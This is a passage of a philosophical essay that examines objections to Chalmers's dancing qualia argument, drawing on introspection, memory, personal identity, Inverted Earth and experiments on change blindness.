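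The reply is less successful against another part of the objection. Chalmers's setup makes it impossible for the subject to form the correct judgment, however carefully they attend to the apple, so it is not obvious that we should find their failure incredible.

### The introspection module

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who also criticized Chalmers's other replacement argument in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), raised this difficulty in 2010 with a deliberately simple model. In the model, people introspect using a module near the front of the brain, which receives input from the visual cortex at the back. Someone then changes the visual cortex so that it produces a radically different experience but sends exactly the same signals forward. It would not be surprising if the module failed to register the difference.

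Schwitzgebel compares the dancing qualia case to the skeptical story of a brain in a vat, which receives the same sensory signals as a brain in a normal body. The person doesn't notice that the surrounding world is missing, but we don't conclude that they have bad eyesight, because the story is set up so that the senses can't detect the difference. Schwitzgebel thinks the dancing qualia case is similarly set up so that introspection can't detect a change in experience.

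To see how this affects the evidence for step 5, suppose that a person reports a color change 95 percent of the time when something changes color in front of them, and 2 percent of the time when nothing does. In everyday life, a change in color experience also changes what the introspection module receives. Flipping the switch leaves that input the same, so the person will report a change after 2 percent of flips, the same rate as when nothing changes. The 95 percent figure measures how well the module responds to different signals, so it isn't evidence about changes in experience that leave the signals the same.

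The model assumes that visual experience takes place at the back of the brain and could vary independently of the signals that region sends to the rest of the brain. Chalmers would deny that experience varies in this way in the actual world, but that denial is what he is trying to establish. For anyone who has not yet accepted his conclusion, the model offers a simple explanation of how a rational, attentive subject could miss a large change in experience.

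Schwitzgebel also cited change blindness, the failure to detect large changes in a scene. A reader defended Chalmers in the comments, suggesting that the changes people miss in such cases may still make a functional difference and so be ones they could have noticed. In the dancing qualia case, noticing is impossible by hypothesis, which the reader found absurd, though not contradictory. Schwitzgebel replied that he saw nothing implausible about inaccessible changes when the case is designed to hide them.

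Ordinary cases of missing or noticing a change are poor precedents for dancing qualia, where the switch makes no functional difference. A change that people miss but could have caught is compatible with step 5, which only requires that they be able to notice it. Whenever we know that someone has noticed a change in their experience, there was a functional difference for them to pick up. We have no clear example of anyone either noticing or missing a change in experience without a functional difference.

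Schwitzgebel has another reason to distrust introspection. Some people say they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and many other things besides, while others say they experience only what they are attending to. He argues that this is a real disagreement about experience and that at least one side must be radically wrong. Checking can't easily settle it, because thinking about one's feet may create the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. If he is right, sensible people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. However, the disputed experiences are all outside attention, while the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment is staring at the apple.

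### What counts as a pathology

Chalmers limits step 5 to people whose minds are working properly, which raises the question of what "properly" means. Block examines this question for the fading qualia argument in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). He mentions the dancing qualia argument only to say that it uses the same ideas.

The crucial subject in the fading case is Joe, whose brain is part neurons and part silicon. If silicon does not support experience, Joe sees a tepid pink but judges that he is seeing bright red. Chalmers finds this implausible because Joe is rational and has "no functional pathology."

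Block replies that this phrase is ambiguous. The pattern of causes and effects in Joe's brain matches that of a healthy person, so in a purely causal sense nothing is wrong with him. But an experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are seeing pink. Joe's experience does not do this, so in another sense his introspection is broken. Chalmers needs a reason to prefer the purely causal sense, and the only one Block can find is functionalism, which Chalmers cannot assume because he is arguing for it.

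Chalmers could instead list the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and argue that none applies to Joe. Block asks why Joe's own condition should not be on the list.

The objection also applies to the switch, although the subject makes a different mistake. Bill, whose brain has always included the silicon circuit, is not obviously wrong about anything. When he calls his experience "red," he may mean the experience that red things usually give him. But the subject with the switch wrongly judges that the apple looks the same as it did before the flip. Block could say that the surgeon has damaged this person's ability to compare experiences, even though they behave normally on every test. On this view, the damage appears and disappears as the switch is flipped back and forth.

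As evidence that people's judgments can fail to match their experience, Block describes patients who are paralyzed on one side but deny it. When a doctor asks them to raise the paralyzed arm, they say they are raising it, although they can see that it isn't moving. Block admits that these patients are irrational in ways that Joe is not. For example, they fall when they try to walk because they don't know that one leg is paralyzed. But he argues that reasoning and perception depend on different mechanisms, so a person's judgments could stop matching their experience while their reasoning remained intact.

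These patients make such a failure easier to imagine, but their behavior makes the problem obvious, so they do not show that it could happen without any functional difference. What they experience is also unclear. Block notes that in the videos he has seen, nobody asks the patients whether they have an experience of moving the arm.

Block is more persuasive about how little we can infer from familiar cases. The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Block does not take the theory very seriously, but uses it as an example. If it were true, everyone who has ever described their experience accurately would have had working microtubules. Their accuracy would give us little reason to expect accurate descriptions from someone whose microtubules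 a surgeon had replaced with chips. Block thinks a similar point holds for his own, vaguer view that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character.

Mogensen finds Block's charge of question-begging understandable and says the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. He adds that some theories of consciousness locate visual experience in processing at the back of the brain that need not be available for report, so a healthy person might have experiences they could not introspect. Yet he also thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

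Chalmers could try to repair the argument by dropping the notion of pathology and claiming only that we know of no condition that causes large errors about an attended experience without affecting how a person performs. This claim seems true and does not assume functionalism. But it is weak evidence, because nobody could have discovered an error that never affected performance.

### Whether our own qualia might be dancing

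A critic might accept that people notice large changes in their experience under ordinary conditions, but deny this for people with unusual hardware. Chalmers thinks this compromise fails because the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly. He sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should alter experience when these changes do not, and he thinks the only principled place to draw a line is at functional organization.

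But there are other reasonable places to draw the line. If experience depends on the electrochemical character of neurons, as Block suspects, then exchanging one potassium ion for another makes no difference, because the two are chemically alike, but replacing the whole cell with a chip might make a great deal of difference. Similarly, a river remains the same kind of thing as new water replaces old, but not if someone fills it with another liquid. Classifying things by their chemistry is not an arbitrary choice made to protect a theory of consciousness.

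Chalmers's argument is much stronger against views on which finer physical details matter. If the color of an experience depended on the exact positions of molecules in the visual cortex, it would be hard to see how that color could stay the same for even a second. Anyone who held such a view would have to explain why everyone's colors seem so stable, and could not answer that we would notice if they changed.

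Even a critic who draws a sensible line between neurons and chips needs a reason to think that their own qualia are steady. The fact that nobody has ever noticed their qualia changing is not enough, because if qualia changed often without affecting anyone's judgments, people would be just as confident that nothing was happening. The critic can instead argue from simplicity that brain states that are nearly the same in material and organization probably give rise to nearly the same experiences, and that we have no reason to believe in a law that would make experienced colors switch with small molecular changes.

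This is a respectable answer, but it has the odd consequence that the critic's confidence that the apple has looked red all morning depends partly on a theory about brains. Most people would say they know it because they have been looking at the apple. Chalmers can fairly call this a problem with rejecting his premise, though it is a smaller problem than having to admit that our qualia may well be changing without our noticing.

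### Fred and Twin Fred

The philosopher John Hawthorne, in *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, describes two people who have to take this possibility seriously. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that the qualia on the right side of his visual field will suddenly change three or four times during the next five minutes, without his knowing when. This is a lie in Fred's case, and he sees uniform red the whole time, but it is true for Twin Fred, and the right side of his visual field switches between red and blue.

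During the five minutes, each man makes three judgments, which he expresses with the words "Thus is thus." "Thus" stands for a quality of experience he is attending to, as in "I am feeling thus."

| Time | What he compares | Fred's experience | Twin Fred's experience | Is "Thus is thus" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The left side with itself | Red | Red | True for both |
| 3 minutes | The left side with the right | Red, red | Red, red | True for both |
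| 4 minutes | The left side with the right | Red, red | Red, blue | True for Fred, false for Twin Fred |

The judgment at two minutes is trivial, and neither man has any reason to doubt it. Both hesitate at three and four minutes, and Hawthorne thinks they are right to, since Twin Fred's mistake at four minutes shows that such a judgment can be false. Fred's judgments are all true, but he cannot tell that he is not in Twin Fred's situation.

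Suppose the warning says that the right side will be blue for a total of one minute out of the five. A man who fully believes it should be 80 percent confident, at a randomly chosen moment, that the two sides match. If he gives the warning a 50 percent chance of being true, and is otherwise sure that the sides match, he should be 90 percent confident. Neither his judgment that the sides are the same nor a more careful look should change these figures, because the sides would seem the same to him whether or not they matched.

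Hawthorne allows that the rest of us, who have had no such warning, may still know that two parts of our visual field look alike, since the mere possibility of error need not rule out knowledge. He claims only that anyone who accepts that Twin Fred is possible cannot be certain of such things independently of evidence. Milder versions of the mistake may be common. Two paint chips might produce slightly different color experiences that nobody can tell apart, and a person who judged the experiences identical would be wrong.

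Hawthorne mainly wants to challenge a theory of meaning. The names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but nobody needs evidence that Hesperus is Hesperus. Many philosophers conclude that the meaning of a name cannot simply be the thing it refers to, since the two statements would then have the same meaning. Some of them make an exception for words like "thus" when they refer to a quality of one's present experience. If the exception were justified, Twin Fred's judgments at two minutes and three minutes would express the same thought, even though one is trivial and the other could be wrong.

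Chalmers is among the philosophers Hawthorne criticizes. He does not think Twin Fred could exist under the actual laws of nature, but he accepts that physical duplicates with different experiences are logically possible, and Hawthorne's argument requires only that possibility.

Chalmers agrees with part of what Hawthorne says about the case. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) argues that a small class of beliefs about experience cannot be false. A person forms such a belief by attending to a quality and, in the same act, identifying it as the quality it is. Comparing the left and right sides of the visual field takes two acts of attention, and Chalmers says that a belief based on such a comparison can almost certainly be mistaken. He can therefore agree that Fred has reason to hesitate.

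They disagree about whether Twin Fred is rational. Hawthorne thinks Chalmers's earlier work commits him to saying that the two men have different evidence, because a person's evidence includes their experiences. Twin Fred's belief at four minutes would then be wildly at odds with his evidence. Hawthorne finds it implausible to call him irrational for this, and doing so would also be awkward for the dancing qualia argument. Step 5 applies only to rational subjects, so it would not apply to the subject with the switch if people counted as irrational whenever their judgments failed to match their experiences. Chalmers has to use "rational" to mean that the subject reasons normally, whatever they experience, so Block's question about "pathology" applies to "rational" as well.

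In the 2003 paper, Chalmers also complicates the claim that there is no room for new judgments. He suggests that the concept a person forms by attending to an experience has something like a slot that the experience itself fills. If the experience changes rapidly, what the concept stands for changes too, so the belief is never out of date. The subject can therefore think "the apple looks like this" before and after the flip and be right both times, because red fills the slot before and blue fills it after. Some of the subject's beliefs would then change with every flip, even though the subject's functional organization would not.

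This does not give the subject a way to notice the change, because each belief is about the present experience alone. To judge that the color has changed, the subject would have to compare two experiences. Their brain works as it would have without the flip, so they would judge the two experiences to be the same.

Hawthorne's case suggests a version of Chalmers's experiment in which the subject does not need to remember the earlier experience. The left side of the brain does most of the processing for the right half of the visual field, so a surgeon could install a backup circuit for that half alone and ask the subject to look at a large red wall. If silicon gave rise to blue experiences, flipping the switch would make the right half of the wall look blue while the left half still looked red. The subject would look straight at the boundary and call the wall red all over. A critic could still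 say, following Schwitzgebel, that the introspection module receives the signals for a plain red wall. But the critic would have to accept that a healthy person could experience red and blue side by side and be unable to tell them apart.

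## A change in experience and an experience of change

Schwitzgebel and Block allow that the flip changes the subject's experience, but argue that the subject might miss the change. Van Heuveln and colleagues accept that nobody could plausibly miss such a change, but deny that anyone experiences one. In their view, one system has a red experience before the flip, another has a blue experience after it, and neither experiences the difference.

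Van Heuveln and colleagues think Chalmers equivocates between a change in experience and an experience of change. When a taller president replaces a shorter one, the height of the president changes, but nobody has grown. In the same way, they think, Chalmers is wrong to conclude that somebody experiences a change when he has shown only that the experience behind the subject's reports changes from red to blue.

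### CarboBob and SiliBob

Their subject, Bob, has his own visual cortex and a silicon copy of it, and a switch connects one or the other to the rest of his brain. They call the system made up of Bob's body, his original visual cortex and the rest of his brain CarboBob. SiliBob is the same system with the silicon cortex in place of the original. Bob's spoken reports belong to the system whose cortex is connected.

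Van Heuveln and colleagues then ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change when someone flips the switch, which they call the Crucial Question. They say that Chalmers needs the answer to be yes but gives no reason for it.

They raise the possibility that two people take turns using Bob's body, to show how much the argument relies on phrases such as "my experience" and "before my eyes", which suggest a single person from the start. But they advise against resting the case on this possibility. One can reasonably count individuals by their physical makeup, which gives two Bobs, or by their functional organization, which gives one. Since there is no agreement on which is right, any argument from the number of individuals would assume what it was meant to prove. They hope that talk of physical systems is neutral.

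They also suspect that readers imagine a spectator inside the head. In the computation paper, Chalmers writes of red and blue experiences dancing before the system's "inner eye". The rest of Bob's brain sees nothing without a visual cortex, though it is easy to picture it watching images sent by first one cortex and then the other. The warning about the imagery is fair, but the argument doesn't need a spectator, only a subject whose color experience depends on one circuit before the flip and on another afterward.

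The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* distinguishes inversions between two people from inversions within one. John Locke imagined the first kind in the seventeenth century, in a case where violets look to one man the way marigolds look to another and neither can ever find out. The switch was supposed to give one person both experiences. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right, it only recreates Locke's case, because the two experiences belong to separate systems in the same skull.

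Their neutral wording has a drawback. Suppose we define one system as a car with its summer tires and another as the same car with its winter tires. The car changes its tires, but neither system does. Likewise, CarboBob can never acquire a silicon cortex, because having the original cortex is part of what makes a system CarboBob. The Crucial Question still makes sense, since even a system that came into being a moment ago might have an experience as if something had just changed. But answering no would leave open whether Bob, like the car, had gone through a change.

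### Remembered color

Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that the answer must be no. They first suggest that to experience a change of color, a system has to recall the earlier color and compare it with the present one. If the brain kept a databank of color qualities, SiliBob could look up CarboBob's red and notice that the apple is now blue. But according to Chalmers, experiences accompany physical states rather than being physical states themselves, so a brain cannot store them.

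They propose that remembering rebuilds the earlier experience, using some of the mechanisms that were active when it first occurred. These mechanisms are in the visual cortex, so what a remembered color is like depends on the cortex now in use. After the flip, SiliBob remembers looking at the apple, because his memory has the same functional organization as CarboBob's. But the silicon cortex rebuilds the experience, so he remembers the apple as blue. He also sees it as blue now, so nothing seems to him to have changed.

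This story doesn't require two subjects. Suppose Bob is one person throughout. He saw red a second ago, he sees blue now, and his rebuilt memory misleads him about what he saw. The memory argument explains his mistake just as well as it explains SiliBob's. But if Bob is one person, his qualia really are dancing, and the memory argument becomes an objection to step 5, which van Heuveln and colleagues say they accept. They would have to reject that step and agree with Schwitzgebel that an attentive person could miss the change.

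Where remembering happens in the brain also matters. Those who appeal to faulty memory claim only that recall uses some of the mechanisms of seeing, and Chalmers is free to choose which circuit to switch. Suppose a circuit affects the color a person sees but not the color they recall. After the switch, the subject would see blue, remember red and judge the two to be the same. Faulty memory could not explain this judgment, since the memory would be accurate.

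### A brain without a past

Van Heuveln and colleagues next replace the whole brain, so that readers are not tempted to imagine an inner spectator. Each flip instantly creates a copy of Bob's current brain in the other material and destroys the old one. The new silicon brain is just as it would be if there had never been a carbon brain, so its owner does not exclaim that he has just become conscious, and he has no access to the earlier red experience. Readers who are still unconvinced can imagine replacing Bob's whole body as well.

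They consider this equivalent to the original experiment because an idle cortex has no effect on the connected system, so destroying it makes no difference. On their view, replacing the whole brain changes Bob's visual experience only because it replaces the visual cortex. They may be right about which experiences occur, but that doesn't settle who has them. After a whole-brain replacement, we naturally think that there is a new person, who never saw red. This may be why we readily agree that SiliBob notices nothing. If so, our agreement is weak evidence about the exchange of a small circuit.

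The missing past also proves less than it seems to. The brain of someone who has just watched a traffic light turn green could, in principle, have come into existence a moment ago in exactly its present state. It would contain the same traces of the red light, and its owner would have the same impression of having seen the light change. Whether people experience a change therefore depends on what traces their brains now contain, and a brain that could have lacked a past may still contain many such traces.

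Van Heuveln and colleagues' final argument is more exact. Any experience SiliBob has must correspond to one of his physical states, so if he experienced a change in the apple's color, one of those states would have to be responsible. But just after the flip, he is in the same state he would have been in if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. In that case the apple would have looked blue the whole time and he would have experienced no change, so he experiences none after the flip either.

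This is a good argument if experience depends only on a system's present physical makeup, as Chalmers assumes in step 3. It also rules out a possibility left open by the debate about noticing, that the subject might feel a jolt at the flip but be unable to judge that anything had happened. Bill, who has always had the silicon circuit, presumably feels no jolt when he looks at an apple. After the flip the subject is physically just like Bill, and so feels no jolt either.

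But Chalmers already accepts the conclusion, since in step 4 the subject does not notice the flip. He needs the subject's experience to change without the subject experiencing the change, because that is the situation he finds incredible. Answering no to the Crucial Question is therefore consistent with his argument, provided that the red and blue experiences belong to one subject. The dispute is about how many subjects there are, the question van Heuveln and colleagues hoped to avoid.

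### The size of the swap

On a web page of informal replies to his critics, which he stopped updating around 2005, Chalmers concedes that the argument fails if the flip replaces one individual with another. He kept the exchanged part below 10 percent of the brain for this reason, and he complains that his critics do not really address this limit. He thinks it unlikely that replacing a small part of his visual cortex would change his identity. On the equivocation, he says that he does need one individual to experience a change, in the sense that the changing experiences all belong to that individual. He does not need the individual to notice the change, which is impossible in this setup.

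If 10 percent seems too much, Chalmers offers to exchange 5 percent or less "without too much cost". But this weakens the argument more than he suggests, because halving the share also halves the jump that the series of brains guarantees. At 5 percent, the guaranteed jump for screen red and blue is about 3.8 just-noticeable differences by the 1976 color formula, but only about 1.06 by the 2000 formula. At 4 percent, it is about 0.85 by the 2000 formula, so every step might be too small to notice. A smaller swap avoids this problem only if color experience depends mainly on a small area that the surgeon can exchange all at once.

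Suppose it does. There is good reason to think that one subject survives the exchange. People who lose part of their visual cortex to an injury remain the same people, even though they lose abilities that the flip would preserve. If a person can survive losing a piece of cortex, they could presumably survive having it replaced with a working substitute.

One could say that the person survives but a new subject of experience begins. Suppose Bob is listening to a tune when the surgeon flips the switch. The flip does not affect the parts of his brain responsible for hearing. If it creates a new subject, one subject hears the first half of the tune and another the second. The only reason to believe this would be the change in color experience, which is what we were trying to explain.

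A critic also can't tie each subject to its exact material, because the molecules in the brain change constantly and no subject would last long enough to watch a traffic light change. A critic could say that only a change as great as the one from neurons to silicon matters, but would still have to explain why it matters in such a small region.

The limit raises a puzzle for Chalmers. If Bob survives each exchange of a tenth of his brain, he will still be Bob when his whole brain is silicon. Yet Chalmers allows that exchanging half the brain at once might create a new person. Bob's survival would then depend on how much the surgeon exchanges at a time. Perhaps it does, since people often find gradual replacement easier to accept than sudden replacement. In any case, the dancing qualia argument requires only that Bob survive one small exchange.

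Van Heuveln and colleagues are right that the argument needs an assumption about the subject, and that the popular version, which exchanges the whole visual cortex, includes no defense of it. But they go too far in calling the argument irreparably invalid. It becomes valid with the added premise that the subject remains the same after a small exchange, and that premise is plausible.

### Red and blue side by side

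The red wall experiment, suggested by Hawthorne's case of Twin Fred, does not rely on the premise. The surgeon switches only the circuit that handles color in the right half of the visual field. Neither Chalmers nor van Heuveln and colleagues discuss this version, so the assessment that follows is not theirs.

If silicon gives rise to blue experiences, the subject has red and blue experiences at once after the flip. It therefore doesn't matter whether SiliBob's memories turn blue, or whether the flip creates a new person, since the new person would see both colors too. The surgeon could do without the switch, because someone born with the silicon circuit would have the same divided visual field. The measurements of just-noticeable differences also suit this version better, because the people in those experiments saw the colors together.

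A distinction similar to the one between a change in experience and an experience of change applies here. A critic could say that the two halves of the subject's experience differ, but that the subject does not experience the difference.

This is harder to believe than the claim about time. A person whose experience changes from red to blue no longer has the red when the blue arrives, but a person looking at the divided wall has both at once. Most people would say that having red next to blue, and attending to the boundary, just is experiencing a difference. The argument from physical states doesn't help the critic either. It compared SiliBob with a SiliBob who had always used the silicon cortex and for whom nothing had changed, but someone who had always used the silicon circuit for the right half of the visual field would still have red on one side and blue on the other.

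The person can read a sentence that runs across the middle of the wall and catch a ball that flies from one side to the other. The critic might say that there are now two subjects, one for each half of the wall, but the only reason to divide this person in two would be to avoid the conclusion.

Suppose the surgeon flips the switch once and leaves it alone. The subject's qualia dance again when the subject looks first to one side of an apple and then to the other.

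| Where the subject looks | Half of the visual field containing the apple | Circuit handling its color | Experience of the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right of the apple | Left | Neural | Red |
| To the left of the apple | Right | Silicon | Blue |

The apple changes color with every glance, although the switch stays where it is and the same system stays connected. CarboBob and SiliBob no longer take turns, so the changing colors cannot be explained by switching between them.

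The memory argument could still apply, but only if the brain rebuilds each remembered color with the circuit for the object's current location, rather than the one where the subject originally saw it. When the apple is in the right half of the visual field, the silicon circuit would then rebuild the memory of it, and the subject would remember it as blue. If the brain used the circuit for the original location, the subject would remember red while seeing blue.

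The half-field experiment has to assume that color in each part of the visual field depends on the circuit for that part. A critic could hold instead that the material of the color circuits affects experience only as a whole. Replacing half the circuits might turn the entire wall purple, or leave it red until every color circuit was silicon. Either way, there would be no border, and glancing from side to side would not change the apple's apparent color. The surgeon would have to go back to switching the whole visual field, and the critic could again appeal to memory or to a change of subject.

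### Coffee tasters and crossed nerves

Memory plays a part in several other cases where people's experience may have changed without their knowing it. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) describes two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, who both loved the coffee when they started work about six years ago and now dislike it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever but his standards have changed. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee no longer tastes to him as it did.

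Chase and Sanborn both rely on their memory of the old taste, and either could be wrong. Chase's experience of the coffee may have drifted too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may misremember the old taste, like an adult who finds a childhood treehouse smaller than he remembers. Tests can provide some evidence. If Chase cannot recognize a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, we should doubt what he says about how coffee tasted to him six years ago. But Dennett argues that tests of behavior could not distinguish a small change in how the coffee tastes to him from a small change in his standards, and that Chase's own opinion is no better evidence.

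Dennett makes the same point with an imagined surgery. A surgeon could make grass look red to you when you wake up by inverting the signals early in your visual system. Or the surgeon could leave those signals alone and invert the links to memory that your brain uses to compare today's colors with yesterday's. You would be equally shocked by either operation, and you could not tell by introspection which one you had undergone.

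In another of his cases, a surgeon crosses Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty, and Chase gradually adapts until he behaves as he did before. Perhaps sugar tastes sweet to him again, or perhaps it still tastes salty but his memories have changed to match, so he thinks it always tasted salty. On the second account, Chase is in much the same position as SiliBob.

| Case | Present experience | Memory of past experience | Does anything seem different? |
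|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on early visual signals | Changed | Unchanged | Yes |
| Surgery on links to memory | Unchanged | Changed | Yes |
| Chase after adapting, if his memories have changed | Changed | Changed to match | No |
| SiliBob, if his cortex rebuilds his memories | Changed | Changed to match | No |

These cases support van Heuveln and colleagues' claim that memory is not an independent check on past experience. A change in memory can hide a change in experience or create the impression of one. But none of the cases is a precedent for an instant change in experience without any functional difference. The surgeons alter how the brain works, Chase's adaptation alters it again, and the coffee tasters' change took years.

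Dennett's argument is also hard to use in support of the story about SiliBob. He concludes that qualia do not exist, partly because he thinks nothing could settle whether Chase's taste or his memory has changed. But the story requires a definite fact about the color of the apple SiliBob remembers.

*inversion against intentionalism* quotes a similar story by Block about a man with color-inverting lenses. The man remembers that grass used to look to him the way blood looks now. He becomes functionally normal only when amnesia removes his memories of life before the lenses. Chalmers's subject needs no amnesia, because the switch never disturbs normal functioning.

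### Inverted Earth

*Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes a planet where everything has the complementary color of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants use color words the other way around, so they call their yellow sky "blue." Scientists kidnap you while you are unconscious, put color-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. The lenses cancel the inverted colors, so you notice no difference when you wake up.

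Block argues that after enough years among these people, your word "blue" and the thoughts you express with it come to be about yellow, as theirs are. But the sky still looks to you as it always did. If so, what an experience is like cannot be the same as what it represents.

The philosophers Michael Tye and William Lycan defended the opposite view, that color experience could change along with what it represents. They suggested that the traveler would not notice, because her memories of Earth would change as well. Tye added that recalling an image is more like making a sketch than taking out a stored photograph. Van Heuveln and colleagues say something very similar about SiliBob.

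Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, replies that this shows at best that the traveler would miss a change if there were one, and gives no reason to think there is one. This objection is a serious problem for Tye and Lycan's defense, but not for van Heuveln and colleagues. Chalmers has already supposed that the flip changes the subject's experience, so they only have to say what would happen next.

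Bartlett also points out that if recall is like sketching, some travelers might misremember Earth's colors, but others might recall them correctly. A surgeon could even give a traveler a photographic memory. The same is true of SiliBob, so the memory argument cannot establish that every subject of the switch would remember blue.

Inverted Earth is not an example of a sudden change. According to Bartlett, Tye and Lycan both admit that the traveler's experience would have to change gradually for her not to notice, and Lycan suggests that the change might be too slow for human vision to detect. In the dancing qualia case, any change would happen suddenly, at the flip of a switch, while someone stares at an apple.

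Block's reasoning about the traveler is closer to step 5 than his criticism of Chalmers suggests. Bartlett quotes him as saying in 1994 that, because she notices no difference, we can infer that her qualia are the same. Block would not accept this inference for Joe, the part-silicon subject of the fading qualia argument. He can consistently treat them differently if he thinks that noticing is reliable in people with ordinary brains, since only the traveler has one.

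Gibbons (2005), in *Qualia*, draws a different lesson from the same planet. When the traveler first arrives, she says that fire hydrants seem red to her, and she is right. Decades later she says it again, but by then she has learned the colors of things around her, and her word "red" refers to the color of the local fire hydrants, which is green. She is sincere and as well placed as anyone to know how things seem to her, so her statement is true. But it now means that fire hydrants seem green to her, so how things seem to her has changed without her noticing.

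Gibbons also gives the more familiar example of rose-colored glasses. The world looks rosy when you put them on, but it looks normal again once you are used to them, and you don't notice it changing back. If he is right, people can fail to notice a change in how things seem. He adds that we should therefore distrust the similar intuition that qualia cannot change without our noticing.

Gibbons's examples involve slow changes, though, while step 5 concerns a sudden change in something the subject is attending to. His reasoning also implies, unexpectedly, that the apple seems red to the subject throughout the switch. The subject's surroundings and language stay the same, so "The apple seems red to me" means the same thing before and after, and the subject sincerely believes it both times. Gibbons assumes that people are generally in a position to know how things seem to them, so this belief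 should be true both times.

Gibbons leaves open whether qualia are something other than the way things seem. A critic who thinks the flip changes qualia could say that they are, and that the apple still seems red even though the subject's quale has changed from red to blue. The critic would then have to explain what makes the new quale blue when the apple doesn't seem blue to the subject.

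## Attention and change blindness

According to step 5, a person paying full attention could notice a change from red to blue. Chalmers has to mention attention because people often miss changes in things they are not attending to. Someone absorbed in a book may not notice the sky turning from gray to orange. If the subject were reading when the surgeon flipped the switch, their failure to notice would have an ordinary explanation, and an opponent could accept it without changing their view.

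Chalmers concedes that the argument doesn't rule out silicon changing experiences that the subject isn't attending to. Suppose the subject is staring at the apple while a red curtain hangs at the edge of their visual field. The switch might make the curtain look green without the subject noticing, and step 5 gives us no reason to doubt this.

### Color at the edge of vision

Chalmers replies that anyone who exploits this gap would have to hold that experience depends on functional organization alone where the subject is attending, and partly on material everywhere else. The curtain would presumably turn from green back to red whenever the subject attended to it. He calls such a position "theoretically unsatisfying in the extreme."

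The position is less arbitrary than he suggests. Attention changes what the brain does with a color, making it easier to remember, describe and act on. One could suppose that the look of an attended color depends on these widespread effects, which a silicon copy preserves, while the look of an unattended color depends on the chemistry of a small local circuit. This would at least give attention a role in the explanation, whereas a law that allowed only slight inversions would have no similar rationale.

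But Chalmers does not mention one difficulty. Attention comes in degrees, and the subject's experience of the curtain has to change from green to red as their attention moves to it. If the change happens once they are attending closely enough to notice large changes, their qualia dance after all. To avoid this, the change must always finish before attention reaches that level. This would be a suspicious coincidence, unless the same brain activity both determines the experienced color and makes noticing possible.

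The gap covers a large area. According to the experimental paper *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, 99 percent of the visual field lies outside the small central region where the retina has no rods. People can attend to parts of this area without moving their eyes, so the surgeon could flip the switch again after asking the subject to attend to the curtain. Step 5 would then apply to the curtain, but not to whatever the subject was now ignoring.

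One could also deny that people experience color where they are not attending. There would then be no color experience at the edge of vision for the silicon circuit to invert, and the gap would close. Whether unattended experience exists is one of the main questions in the debate over change blindness.

### Changes that people fail to see

In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark introduced the flicker method. A photograph appears twice, then an altered version appears twice, and the cycle repeats. Each image appears for 240 milliseconds and is followed by a gray screen for 80 milliseconds. In each experiment, ten people searched for one large change in each of 48 photographs of real scenes. An object might switch from blue to red, move, or disappear and reappear. The participants knew what kinds of change to expect.

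Without the gray screens, viewers found the change in 0.9 seconds on average. With the screens, they took 4.7 seconds if the change affected something that other viewers had mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it affected something none of them had mentioned. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find. Naming the changed object in advance made the search much faster, so the screens had not made the objects hard to see.

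Rensink and colleagues explain that a sudden change in part of a scene normally attracts attention by producing a brief local signal, rather like a flash of movement. The gray screen produces such signals everywhere at once, so the observer has to check the scene item by item. They conclude that people see an object change only if they are attending to it at the time, and that having attended to it earlier does not help. This fits step 5, which does not cover objects the subject is ignoring.

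Other experiments seem to involve changes in things people are attending to. In the best known, reported in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998), an experimenter asked 15 pedestrians on a university campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. Behind the door, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who then continued the conversation. The two men wore different clothes, had clearly different voices and differed in height by about 5 centimeters. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported the change.

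The 7 who noticed were all students of about the same age as the experimenters. Simons and Levin suspected that the older pedestrians had seen only "a student" and had not noticed his individual features. They repeated the experiment with the same two men dressed as construction workers, and this time stopped only students. When asked whether they had seen anything unusual, 4 of 12 reported the change. Another 3 claimed to have noticed when asked directly, but could not accurately describe any difference between the men. One student who missed the change said she had seen only a construction worker.

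These samples are small, but Simons and Ambinder (2005) cite similar failures with the main actors in films, and conclude that attention may be necessary but not sufficient for detecting a change. However, a person can attend to someone without attending to the color of his shirt. The pedestrians were working out a route and had no reason to memorize the stranger's appearance. Chalmers's subject, by contrast, is attending to the color of the apple, which is what is supposed to change.

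### Slow changes and missing color

People can also miss a change when nothing interrupts their view. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs in which one object changed color, appeared or disappeared over 12 seconds. They searched for the change and had to click on it afterward. A second group saw the same changes happen during a quarter-second gray screen, and a third tried to guess from a single photograph what would change. In a preliminary test, nine people saw the changes happen instantly, without a gray screen.

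| How the change happened | Color changes located | Appearances and disappearances located |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly, in full view | 92% | 97% |
| During a gray screen | 41% | 57% |
| Slowly, in full view | 31% | 64% |
| No change shown, location guessed | 20% | 16% |

If people who miss a color change still click in the right place 20 percent of the time by guessing, they really saw only about 14 percent of the slow changes and 26 percent of those behind a gray screen. Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect a visible change to attract their attention, and so make little effort to remember the colors. One participant in a pilot study thought she did better when she studied each picture at the start, closed her eyes until the end and then looked for a difference.

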